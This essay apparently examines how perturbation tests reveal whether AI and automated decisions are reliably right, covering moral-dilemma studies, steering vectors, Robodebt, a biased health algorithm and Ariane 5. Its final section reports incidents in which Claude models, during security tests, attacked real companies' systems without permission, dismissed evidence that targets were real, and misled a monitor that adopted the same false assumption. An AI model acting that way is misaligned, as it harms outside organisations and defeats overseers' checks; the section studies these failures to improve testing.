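| Giving the story with no instructions at all | 55.0% |

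The last three rows come from 100 unedited posts, chosen so that four kinds of verdict were equally common. In the full collection, most verdicts go against the other party, and those rarely flip, so these figures would probably be lower there.

The most important result for delegation is that in 37.9 percent of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under surface edits but changed with the point of view. A tester who tried only surface edits would have called all of these verdicts stable. A stability score therefore depends on the test, and means little unless the tester names it.

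Repeating the question is an even poorer guide. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1 percent of the posts, the highest rate of the four models. But moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 39 percent of its verdicts, also the highest rate. DeepSeek V3's verdicts varied most on repetition, yet only 19 percent changed when the instructions moved. The 39 and 19 percent figures are each based on 100 posts, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

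In a larger sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, only 35.7 percent of model-post pairs had the same verdict under all three ways of asking. This figure probably exaggerates how unstable the judgements were, because one of the three ways gave the models no instructions. They wrote free-form advice, and another model had to infer whom they blamed. That model agreed with human raters only about half the time, and the raters agreed with each other on about two thirds of the answers. Across the three versions that asked for a verdict from a list, about 65 percent of verdicts on unedited posts stayed the same.

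The figure for point of view covers two kinds of rewrite. One told the story in the third person, and 27.3 percent of verdicts changed. The other kept the first person and mainly removed the forum's slang, ending with a question like "Am I at fault?", and 21.3 percent changed. So most of the effect appeared without a change of narrator. The verdict labels also changed, from the forum's acronyms to phrases such as "in the wrong". Oh and Demberg found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that very slight changes to labels could alter conclusions about which lives a model preferred to save, though the models they tested are now old. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also accept that a new point of view can subtly change how intentional an act seems, which may be morally relevant.

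They treat the effect of surface edits as noise because the models' judgments also varied on 8.3 percent of posts across three runs on the same text. That baseline is too high. Three runs are more likely to disagree among themselves than a single new run is to differ from the majority of the first three, so surface edits probably have a small effect of their own.

Persuasive sentences are harder to classify. In one post, a man hesitates when his girlfriend, who gets anxious from caffeine, asks him for a cup of Earl Grey. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. After a rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of them blamed him. His actions were the same in both versions, which suggests a failure, but the new sentence is some evidence about his attitude, and a human reader might also think less of him for it. Across the collection,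 having narrators defend themselves in the text raised the share of verdicts against them by 1.9 percentage points.

A model can also be stable on one dilemma and unstable on a closely related one. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) uses two cases in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes. In the first, they can pull a lever to divert it towards one person. In the second, they can stop it only by pushing a person off a footbridge into its path. Across four wordings of the lever case, OpenAI's reasoning models chose to pull the lever 86 to 100 percent of the time. In the footbridge case, o3-mini chose to push in 2 percent of its responses to the original wording and 71 percent of its responses to another. Part of that difference reflects refusals, since the reasoning models often declined to answer the original wording. But someone who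 tested only the lever case would have concluded that these models had settled views about sacrificing one person to save others.

Longer reasoning did not solve the problem on the Reddit posts either, as four reasoning models changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts on the sample of 1,200. When a model rechecked its conclusion under all three ways of asking, its three verdicts agreed on 37.9 percent of posts, compared with 76.2 percent when it never rechecked. An organisation that can read a model's reasoning could treat such rechecking as a warning and refer those cases to a person without further tests.

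### Changing something that might matter

Those edits should not have changed the verdict much, but Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, made changes that psychologists know affect people's moral judgements. In one of their dilemmas, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers could make the benefit explicit (killing him would prevent greater loss of life), add emotion (the hostages' terrified screams) or make the victims people close to you (the hostages are your family). They applied such changes to 302 dilemmas, each setting a moral rule against a reason to break it, and asked 22 models what they would do, 60 times per version.

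Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. A shift of that size often doesn't change the majority verdict. If a model goes from breaking the rule in 10 percent of its answers to 20 percent, a tester who records only its usual answer will see no change. Models that followed the rules most firmly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others, so a firm verdict on the plain version of a case doesn't predict how a model will respond to a fuller one.

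Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas, showing each person only one version of each dilemma. People responded most to closeness to the victims (12.2 points), then to emotion (10.5), and least to explicit benefits (8.3). Explicit benefits had the largest effect on most of the models.

Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily respond to changes as people did. GPT-4o mini matched people's preferences on 65 percent of the original dilemmas, while OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, matched them on only 35 percent. Yet OpenHermes's pattern of shifts across the dilemmas was closer to people's, with a correlation of 0.52 for explicit benefits and 0.61 for emotion, against 0.40 and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. With 20 dilemmas, any correlation below about 0.45 could easily be chance, so the ranking of the two models is uncertain. It is safer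 to conclude that an AI that agrees with a hospital's staff on standard cases may disagree with them once the details change.

Whether the models should have shifted is partly a moral question. A utilitarian who gives everyone's welfare equal weight would say that whether you may kill the gang leader doesn't depend on whether the hostages are your family, so the 10-point shift is an error. Someone who believes in special duties to relatives would find the same shift reasonable. Making the benefit explicit raises a similar difficulty, because the original dilemma already implies it, and a model that had taken it into account would have no reason to shift. So a tester can't sort input perturbations into relevant and irrelevant ones without first taking a position on some of the disputed values.

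Sauter and Schirmer did not try morally irrelevant changes, as they acknowledge, so some of the shift might have followed any edit to the text. The Reddit study made few changes that clearly ought to reverse a verdict. Judging a system requires testing both kinds of change. Suppose model A changes its verdict after 5 percent of irrelevant edits and 10 percent of edits that should reverse it, while model B changes after 15 percent and 80 percent. Model B is much better despite being less stable, because model A hardly responds to the facts.

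Developers could also produce model A's stability deliberately. Sauter and Schirmer compared the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B when it read an original dilemma and when it read an altered one, averaged the differences, and subtracted that average from the model's internal state as it answered. A large enough subtraction stopped the model from shifting towards breaking the rule, and lowered its scores on general tests by only 1 to 3 points. This might be useful for a legal assistant that must apply a rule strictly. But a vendor could also use it to raise a model's stability score by making the model respond less to context, without improving any of its judgements.

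### Familiar answers to altered cases

Insensitivity is easiest to recognise when the altered case has a clear answer. In an old puzzle, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son!" The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning*, by Shelly Soffer and colleagues (2025), changed the story to say that the father is the surgeon. Some models still answered that the surgeon was the mother, according to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where some of the researchers work.

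The researchers also altered a standard case in medical ethics, in which parents refuse a blood transfusion that their child needs to survive. In the altered version, the parents have already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. Mount Sinai's account gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how often models make this mistake.

A model that recommends overriding the parents in both versions is wrong in the second, because their refusal was the reason to override them and they have now consented. As with the agents that cancelled flights despite contradictory instructions, a stability test that included the changed fact would count this error as a success. Even if the test only reworded the altered case and kept the consent, a model that recognised the familiar story might give the familiar answer every time.

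*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) measures the same habit using questions that have right answers. It compares genuine riddles, which require an inventive reading, with questions that look like riddles but have plain, literal solutions. Nine models averaged 84.9 percent on the genuine riddles and 50.7 percent on the lookalikes. To test whether a model had memorised a riddle, the researchers gave it the first 40 percent of the text and asked it to continue word for word. With each one-unit increase in their measure of memorisation, the odds of solving the riddle rose by 43 percent and the odds of solving its lookalike fell by 24 percent.

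Memory of a famous riddle therefore makes the right answer stable on the riddle itself, but may make the wrong answer just as stable on a lookalike. This would lower the likelihood ratio of stability on unusual cases that resemble famous ones. A hospital is likely to meet such cases, because textbooks contain hundreds of standard dilemmas and real patients seldom match them in every detail.

A tester can look for the problem by writing a second version of each important case, with one fact changed so that the right decision is different. If a model recommends a transfusion over the parents' objections, the tester gives it the same case with consenting parents. If the model still recommends overriding them, the tester has found the error, even without a settled view about the original dilemma. But the tester has to know which fact to change. Soffer and colleagues knew that the right decision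 depended on the parents' refusal, but in a new case the tester may overlook the same fact as the model.

### Keeping a verdict in an argument

Another way to perturb a decision is to present an opposing argument, which adds no facts about the case but may point out something the first verdict missed. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) chose the 1,000 Reddit posts on which commenters disagreed most and had pairs of models judge them. When two models disagreed, each received the other's verdict and explanation and could revise its own, for up to four rounds. The researchers instructed the models to aim for the correct verdict and not to change theirs merely to reach agreement.

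GPT-4.1 revised its verdict on 3.1 percent of the posts when it debated Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6 percent when it debated Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude and Gemini revised theirs on 28 to 41 percent. These percentages understate the difference because they include all the posts on which the models agreed at once. Claude changed its verdict on 282 of the 339 posts where it and GPT-4.1 initially disagreed, while GPT-4.1 did so on 31. Gemini changed its verdict on 412 of the 464 posts where it and GPT-4.1 initially disagreed, while GPT-4.1 did so on 6.

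Someone looking for stable decisions would choose GPT-4.1, but the debates don't show whether it was right to keep its verdicts. It had initially sided with the narrator against the other party on about 80 percent of the posts, while Claude and Gemini did so on a little over half. It may have judged these cases well and recognised weak objections, or it may have been inclined to excuse the narrator whatever the counterargument. The posts have no established correct verdicts to check against, and the researchers chose them because people had disagreed about them.

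The order in which the models answered also mattered. In a second format, they took turns, and later models saw the earlier verdicts before giving their own. GPT-4.1, which had almost never given up its own verdict in the first format, now conformed strongly to the others' verdicts. Its earlier firmness was at least partly a tendency to repeat itself, which is a poor reason to let it decide. A useful test would give the model a sound objection and a bad one, in both orders, and check whether it can tell them apart.

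### Whether a value perturbation changes the values

A language model has no published weights to adjust, so a tester has to change its values indirectly, and may change something else.

One method is to add a steering vector, a list of numbers, to the model's internal state while it writes. Sauter and Schirmer used one to adjust sensitivity to context. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built vectors for Kantian ethics and act utilitarianism. They gave a model the same dilemmas twice, first with a neutral request for a decision and then with an instruction to reason as a Kantian, and recorded its internal state each time. The average difference between the two states is a Kantian vector. They built the utilitarian vector the same way.

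Researchers usually check such a vector by comparing its effect with no steering and with a random vector. If the Kantian vector produces more Kantian reasoning than either, it seems to work. Xu and Sun point out that it might simply produce more moral theorising of every kind. Their competing-target test therefore compares it with the vector for the rival theory. An evaluator, itself a language model, scores every response from 0 to 1 for its use of Kantian reasoning, $K$, and again for its use of utilitarian reasoning, $U$. Writing $K(v)$ and $U(v)$ for the scores under vector $v$, the test computes

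$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(K(v_K)-K(v_U)\big)+\big(U(v_U)-U(v_K)\big)\Big]$$

The first bracket measures how much more Kantian the responses are under the Kantian vector than under the utilitarian one, and the second measures how much more utilitarian they are under the utilitarian vector than under the Kantian one. Suppose both scores are 0.3 without steering, and each vector raises both to 0.5. Each vector would look successful on the usual check because it raised the score for its own theory by 0.2. But both brackets are zero, because the two vectors had the same effect on the scores.

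This is close to what happened in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Written instructions to follow one theory or the other scored between about 0.75 and 1 on the test. No pair of vectors in the main experiment reached 0.083, the smallest difference Xu and Sun had decided in advance to count as useful, and the statistical upper limits were all below 0.056. At the lower strength, from a fifth to more than half of the paired responses were identical word for word. In two of the models, nearly all of these identical responses differed from what the model wrote without steering, so both vectors had changed the response in the same way.

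The reason lies in how the vectors point. Xu and Sun split each one into a part that the two share, $s$, and a part that separates them, $d$:

$$v_K = s+d, \qquad v_U = s-d$$

The part that separated the two vectors made up only 5 to 8 percent of each vector's squared length, so they pointed only about 26 to 33 degrees apart. The part they shared closely resembled the vector for an instruction to apply *some* ethical framework, without saying which. The vectors therefore reflected the request to reason about ethics much more than the choice of theory.

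An auditor who used these vectors to steer the model towards Kant, then towards utilitarianism, and got the same verdict both times could easily conclude, wrongly, that the decision holds on both theories. In the clinic with one dose and three patients, that kind of agreement was a good reason to stop arguing about the theories. Here the model would have applied much the same mixture of reasons both times. Despite the vectors' names, the steering would not have changed the model's values, so the matching verdicts are no evidence about what would happen if the values did change.

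Steering doesn't always fail in this way. Xu and Sun used the same method to build vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which have less in common, and at double strength these did separate the responses. They could also separate the two moral theories to some extent by using $d$ alone at higher strength. Within their limits on lost quality, this had 25% to 40% of the effect of written instructions. The models were small, and the central comparison used 32 dilemmas. A second evaluator agreed only weakly with the first about Kantian reasoning, although it reached the same conclusions about the vectors. The scores also rate the reasons a response gives, so they don't show how often steering would have changed a verdict.

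Written instructions look like the better tool, and the evidence for them comes from much stronger models. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition, pleasure and power. They told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone who puts one value above all others, and had another model rate how strongly the answers expressed each of the ten. The chosen value ranked first in all 20 combinations of model and value. Without the instruction, power ranked ninth for GPT-5.2 and last for Qwen3-Max.

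That is a very blunt perturbation. Testing a disagreement about whether being young is worth 20 points or 10 requires an instruction that halves the weight and changes nothing else. Putting one value above all others doesn't show that a model can follow such an instruction. The experiment shows that words can greatly change the values a model expresses, which is necessary for a finer test but not sufficient.

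It is also unclear whether the model's own values change or whether it is playing a role. Even when Zhang, Xiao and colleagues invited ten models to speak well of power and conformity, the average ratings for both stayed slightly negative. Playing a role is enough if the hospital wants to know whether people with different values would choose different patients, because the model only has to predict their choices correctly. But if the hospital worries that the AI's own values are slightly wrong, it learns little from role-play, because the model stops playing the role when the instruction is removed.

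The same experiments show that an ordinary change of wording can shift a model's values by accident. In one version, the prompt warned that delay would cause a systemic failure and demanded an immediate choice. In all ten models, security then rose in priority relative to the other values, and pleasure fell. A tester who adds urgency to see whether a model still reasons well under pressure might therefore also change the priority it gives to security. If the verdict changes, she can't tell whether the pressure impaired the model's reasoning or shifted its values.

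### Random noise and directed edits

A tester with access to a model's parameters might prefer to change them directly. The easiest way is to add random noise, but a verdict that survives the noise may still depend on the exact values. Ji (2026), in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, compared random changes with deliberate ones in networks small enough to understand.

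The networks chose between two workshops that a community group could run. In one example, the group had promised to run a workshop for two people but could instead run one for five. Ji trained 12 networks to keep the promise whenever that conflicted with helping more people, and also to answer factual questions, such as which workshop would help more people. The edit changed 48 numbers that specified which question a network was answering, so that "Which should the group choose?" had the same internal effect as "Which helps more people?"

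After the edit, every network chose the larger group in every conflict Ji tested, whichever workshop came first in the description. None had done so in any conflict before the edit. Random changes of the same size to the same 48 numbers produced a consistent switch in only 0.28 percent of conflicts. Testing with random noise alone would therefore have made the networks' promise-keeping look almost perfectly stable, although a deliberate change of equal size reversed it completely.

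Geometry explains much of the difference. A change to $n$ numbers has a direction in a space with $n$ dimensions, and a random direction typically overlaps with any particular one by only about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap. With 48 numbers this is 0.14, so only about a seventh of a random change typically acts along the line of the deliberate edit, and half the time it pushes the wrong way. For noise spread over all the parameters of a model with 8 billion of them, the overlap is about 0.00001. Many directions might alter a verdict in a model that large, so the figure doesn't tell us how often noise would change one. It does show why random noise is a very inefficient way to look for a specific change of values.

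In an earlier experiment, Ji added noise to all 322 parameters of a still smaller network. The largest random changes reduced its accuracy on which option helped more people from 100 to 87.1 percent, but they didn't produce a single consistent switch from keeping the promise to helping the larger group. When Ji instead moved the parameters by the same amount towards those of a copy trained to favour the larger group, the network's choice switched in every conflict and its factual answers stayed intact.

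Training also changes a network in a particular direction. Ji tried a single step in the direction that would best teach the network to favour the larger group. At half the size of the largest random changes, this step switched the decision in 97.9 percent of conflicts, while random changes of the same size switched none. The step also reduced accuracy on the factual question to 85.2 percent. The changes a deployed system will undergo, such as an update or further training on people's preferences, come from training, so they resemble this step far more than random noise.

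The edit to the 48 numbers changed every verdict, but it did so by making the networks ignore promises, not by changing the values they applied. Ji tested the edited networks with a rule that a promise should be broken only when the other workshop helped at least three more people. They also broke it when the other workshop helped just one more.

A second experiment did change a weight in the intended sense. Here a network reads the descriptions, works out the number of people each workshop would help, and adds a bonus for a promise. With $n$ people and a bonus of $w$, a workshop scores

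$$n+w$$

The trained networks had a bonus of about 12 for an ordinary promise and 24 for a formal pledge. Ji reduced these to 2.5 and 4.5. A promised workshop for three people then scored 5.5, so it beat an unpromised workshop for five but lost to one for six. One network's recorded choices matched this exactly. The table gives the results for ordinary promises, counting a choice only if it was the same in both orders.

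| Change to the network | Kept the promise when 1 or 2 more people would benefit | Chose the larger group when 3 to 6 more would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| Both bonuses reduced | 91.7% | 100% |
| Answering "Which helps more people?" instead | 0% | 100% |
| Random changes to the two bonuses | 56.7% | 47.5% |

The right-hand column doesn't show the difference between the second row and the third. Only the cases where the verdict should stay the same show that one edit changed the weight of a promise and the other removed it.

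The last row is an important exception to the weakness of random noise. These random changes were as large as the deliberate edit but affected only the two bonuses. With only two numbers to change, a random direction is often roughly the right one. A calculation from the sizes of the bonuses suggests that about 40 percent of random directions would lower the bonus for an ordinary promise enough to reverse these choices, close to what Ji observed. Noise can therefore be a fair test of values if the tester knows which numbers represent them and changes only those. Ji's network was designed with explicit numbers for its values, but nobody has a list of such numbers for a large language model. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors show how easily a direction named for a value can turn out to represent mostly something else.

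So surviving random noise across a whole model doesn't show that a decision would survive a change of values. The experiment can't be used to estimate how often real decisions would fail this harder test, because its networks are tiny, its cases follow one template, and Ji's attempts to train small networks to learn both policies from complete written prompts did not meet the standard set for continuing. But even a toy network is enough to refute the general claim that decisions that survive noise will also survive a change of values.

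### Checking that the perturbation works

Most of the experiments on moral judgement use hypothetical cases with no agreed right answer, and many of the models tested are small or outdated. Newer models may follow instructions about values more exactly, or may be better at producing the reasons a tester expects while keeping the same verdict.

A tester can guard against the second possibility without knowing the right answer by first trying the perturbation on a case where it must change the verdict. Before judging the vectors, Xu and Sun similarly confirmed that written instructions could separate the two theories. Ji ran this check using large and small differences in the number of people helped.

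For the lung ranking, suppose the AI is told to give patients under 18 an allowance of 10 points instead of 20. The girl with 57 points would drop to 47 and should still rank above the man with 43. The tester should also try a girl with 45 points, 20 of them for her age, and a man with 40. The new instruction lowers her score to 35, so the man should now rank first. A third version of the instruction, which only repeats that the allowance is 20 points, should change neither ranking. If the AI ranks the second girl first under every version, it has not applied the new weight, and the first girl's unchanged place does not show whether the dispute over age matters.

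## Deployed systems that were consistent and wrong

A tester could try the lung ranking on a second girl in a few minutes. In four well-documented failures, a comparable test was possible beforehand, but the people responsible either didn't run it or ignored the result. Two of the four systems used no machine learning, so it is easy to trace what stayed the same and why it was wrong.

### A false debt from a yearly average

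In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later called Robodebt, to recover overpaid income support. People on support had reported their earnings every fortnight, and their payments fell in any fortnight they earned more than a set amount. The scheme compared those reports with the yearly earnings that employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, the Department of Human Services asked the person to go online and explain the difference. If the person didn't answer or couldn't account for the gap, a computer divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights under review. Wherever the average exceeded the set amount, the computer recorded an overpayment, and the department demanded the money back.

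An invented example with simplified rules shows the problem. Mia earns $1,500 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, a total of $19,500. Then she loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and receives $550 a fortnight in support. The payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $150 in a fortnight. Mia earned nothing while on support, so all her payments were correct. But her employer's record covers the whole year, over which her earnings average $750 a fortnight.

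| | Earnings per fortnight on support | Correct payment | Actual payment | Overpaid in 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | $0 | $550 | $550 | $0 |
| After averaging | $750 | $250 | $550 | $3,900 |

Running the calculation again gives the same debt. Changing the values behind it, if we take those to be a view about how generous support should be, changes the amount but still gives a debt. If payments fall by 40 cents in the dollar instead of 50, Mia's false debt is $3,120, and at 60 cents it is $4,680. If people may earn $300 before losing anything, it is $2,925. The formula gives her a debt under any rule that reduces support at an income of $750 a fortnight, so two politicians who disagree about welfare could each use their own numbers and both conclude that she has to pay.

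Changing the timing of the income would have exposed the error. Suppose Noah also earned $19,500, but as $750 in each of the 26 fortnights, and drew the full $550 in each of the last 13 without reporting his earnings. He owes $3,900. The computer sends Mia and Noah the same bill, although their payslips show that only Noah owes anything. As with the parents who consented to the transfusion, the decision stayed the same when the change in facts should have changed it.

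If Mia's employer had reported the exact dates of her job, averaging over those dates would have been correct for her, but not for someone whose shifts varied from week to week. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later inquiry, points out in The Conversation that the method effectively assumed stable earnings throughout a year. He thinks stable earnings are unlikely for many people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

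The department had used averaging before Robodebt, but only in limited circumstances and often after the person agreed that the average matched their real income. Officers had also examined the file and could ask employers for details. The new scheme aimed to run most cases entirely online, so it removed the officers who might have noticed a payslip. Recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, or face a debt and possibly a 10 percent penalty.

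Officials had evidence of the error early on. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) sets out the history, and Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the main passages. A pilot had implied that 60 percent of the planned interventions would rely on averaging and so produce debts that were probably inaccurate. In January 2017 a long-serving employee told a journalist that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts. According to a summary of the employee's account, staff were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence that people had already supplied. Senior managers measured success by the number of reviews and the savings.

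According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the scheme ended only in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

The court's finding was about the department's authority to decide, not the accuracy of its decisions. An average would sometimes have matched a person's real earnings by chance, but the department still couldn't lawfully treat it as proof of a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that wherever government automates decisions, people should have a clear way to seek a review, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. An outsider with the published formula could have calculated Mia's and Noah's bills in an afternoon.

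### A health score that predicted bills

Varying the generosity of the payments could not have revealed Robodebt's error. Perturbing values could have pointed to the error in an American health care system, which was designed to predict the wrong thing.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that hospitals used to choose patients for a programme offering dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital studied, a score in the top 3 percent automatically identified a patient for enrolment, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th percentile. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year from past insurance claims, and did not use race as an input. Its designers assumed that the patients who would cost the most needed the most help.

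The score predicted costs consistently for Black and White patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5 percent, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. A tester who checked whether patients with equal scores had equal costs would have found little wrong. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

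The gap arose because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients who were just as ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to unequal access to care and to differences in how doctors and patients interact. Patients who can't get to a specialist run up smaller bills, so the algorithm rated them as healthier.

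To see how much the choice of target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on the same data by the same method, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3 percent, using records held out from training.

| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group | Black patients in this group |
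|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness almost doubled the share of Black patients. The figures in the other two columns changed much less, so a developer who compared only overall performance could have concluded that the three targets were roughly interchangeable.

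(The study is better known for a larger change, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, but that comes from a different calculation. It kept the original score and replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill.)

The table shows that the choice of patients depends on whether the programme aims to save money or to help the sickest. Saving money was part of its purpose, so the table alone doesn't prove that cost was the wrong target. The evidence that the score mismeasured need came from medical records, in which Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues found that gap before they changed the target. A developer could have changed the target first, noticed how much the selection changed, and then looked in the records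 to find out why.

They could do this work because they had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health, which outside researchers rarely get. Without the health data, nobody could have compared the health of patients with equal scores or trained an algorithm to predict illness.

Human review corrected little of the error. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who joined the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the most predicted illness among them would have made it 26.9 percent. The doctors had information about each patient's health, but their choices were still close to what the score alone would have produced. Administrative rules also affected who could join, so the doctors may not be entirely to blame.

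The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and got the same result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. They began working together on improving a future version. The reduction was measured on existing records, so it doesn't show how much patients' care changed.

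### Two computers with the same fault

The health score could repeat the same mistake unnoticed for years because an ill patient left out of a programme looks like any other patient left out of it. The error in the Ariane 5 rocket became apparent less than a minute into its first flight, in June 1996.

The Ariane 5 rocket carried two units that measured its motion, one active and one in reserve. Both had the same hardware and ran the same software, most of it from the earlier Ariane 4. One calculation was useful only before lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. It converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit.

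According to the Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the reserve unit then encountered the error and shut itself down, as its specification required. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket broke up and destroyed itself.

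Engineers include a reserve unit because random hardware faults rarely disable both units on the same flight. The software fault was an extreme case of correlated errors, because any trajectory that disabled one unit would also disable the other. The Board noted that both units were still working when the software switched them off. It also criticised the habit of assuming software is correct until it is shown to be faulty, and recommended assuming it is faulty until it is shown to be correct.

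The software had behaved the same way on Ariane 4, where this number never came near the limit. The Board presumed that the engineers had kept the unnecessary calculation because they were reluctant to change software that worked well. A hundred more successful Ariane 4 flights would have improved the record without testing the software near that limit.

The engineers subjected the measuring units to harsher environmental conditions than they expected on Ariane 5, and simulated many complete flights with altered trajectories, atmospheric conditions and equipment failures. But the flight simulations used software models in place of the real units, and the tests of the real units left out Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to omit from the units' specification. The perturbations therefore never tested the real units on the trajectory, which was where the two rockets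 differed.

A ground test that fed a real unit simulated signals from the planned flight would have exposed the fault, and the Board said such a test was feasible. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the units' software on a computer with the rocket's actual trajectory.

The engineers had nearly found the fault by reasoning. An analysis identified seven variables whose conversion might cause this kind of error, and the programmers protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. One of the three was horizontal speed, for which that belief was true on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5.

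### Security tests on real systems

A false belief about the surroundings also contributed to four incidents with Claude models, developed by the AI company Anthropic. In these cases, evidence against the belief kept appearing while the systems were running.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic's longer assessment in September added a fourth incident. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. None of the instructions said which systems the model was allowed to attack.

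Three of the incidents were single runs. The fourth involved four runs of the same exercise, and in each one Claude Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for the fictional one. This shows that the mistake could recur, but Anthropic doesn't say how many other runs of that exercise there were, so the error rate is unknown.

In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it thought this explanation was too generous. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated, and treated signs of the real internet as signs of "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". Anthropic then showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the same model, and the copies judged that 79 percent of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model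 had clearly identified evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 percent.

So the model could recognise the evidence, but it rarely did during the task. It also acknowledged possible harm to real systems less often once it had committed to a harmful plan. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. Tools that read the model's internal activity found hints of doubts it didn't express, but Anthropic regards those results as inconclusive.

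Anthropic also restarted the model from points in the record, with the evidence altered. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the plan, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at around 45 percent. The decision was stable under a change that should have affected it. A line stating that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan in every rerun, although in 22 percent of them the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

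Opus 4.7 needed a different test because it identified the company as real but wrongly treated the exercise as permission.

| What Anthropic added to the record | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's systems |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

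A tester who tried only the registration record would have called the decision stable and missed the false assumption, which trying the operator's note would have revealed. Sufficiently specific questions also revealed it. When Anthropic asked the model whether it had permission, it answered yes 75 percent of the time. Anthropic then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, and the model answered every time that it had none.

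In another incident, the correct decision was the unstable one. An unreleased research model had been attacking outside systems for some time when it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of bounds and stopped. Anthropic reran the model from that moment, allowing up to ten more actions each time, and it stopped in only 5.5 percent of the reruns. An observer who trusted the most frequent result would therefore have wrongly endorsed continuing the attack.

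Some of the models might have stopped sooner if they had been able to hand the task back. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but another configuration mistake prevented it. It tried seven more times before the session ended. Anthropic later reran the research model from around the time its assigned target went offline, this time giving it a way to end its task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up in every rerun. A rule that refers difficult cases to people therefore requires a working way for the system to refer them.

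Having a second AI check the first did not always help. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems reads a model's actions along with its written reasoning. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because it adopted the false assumption in the reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. The monitor's approval was not independent evidence, because it relied on the same false assumption as the model it was checking.

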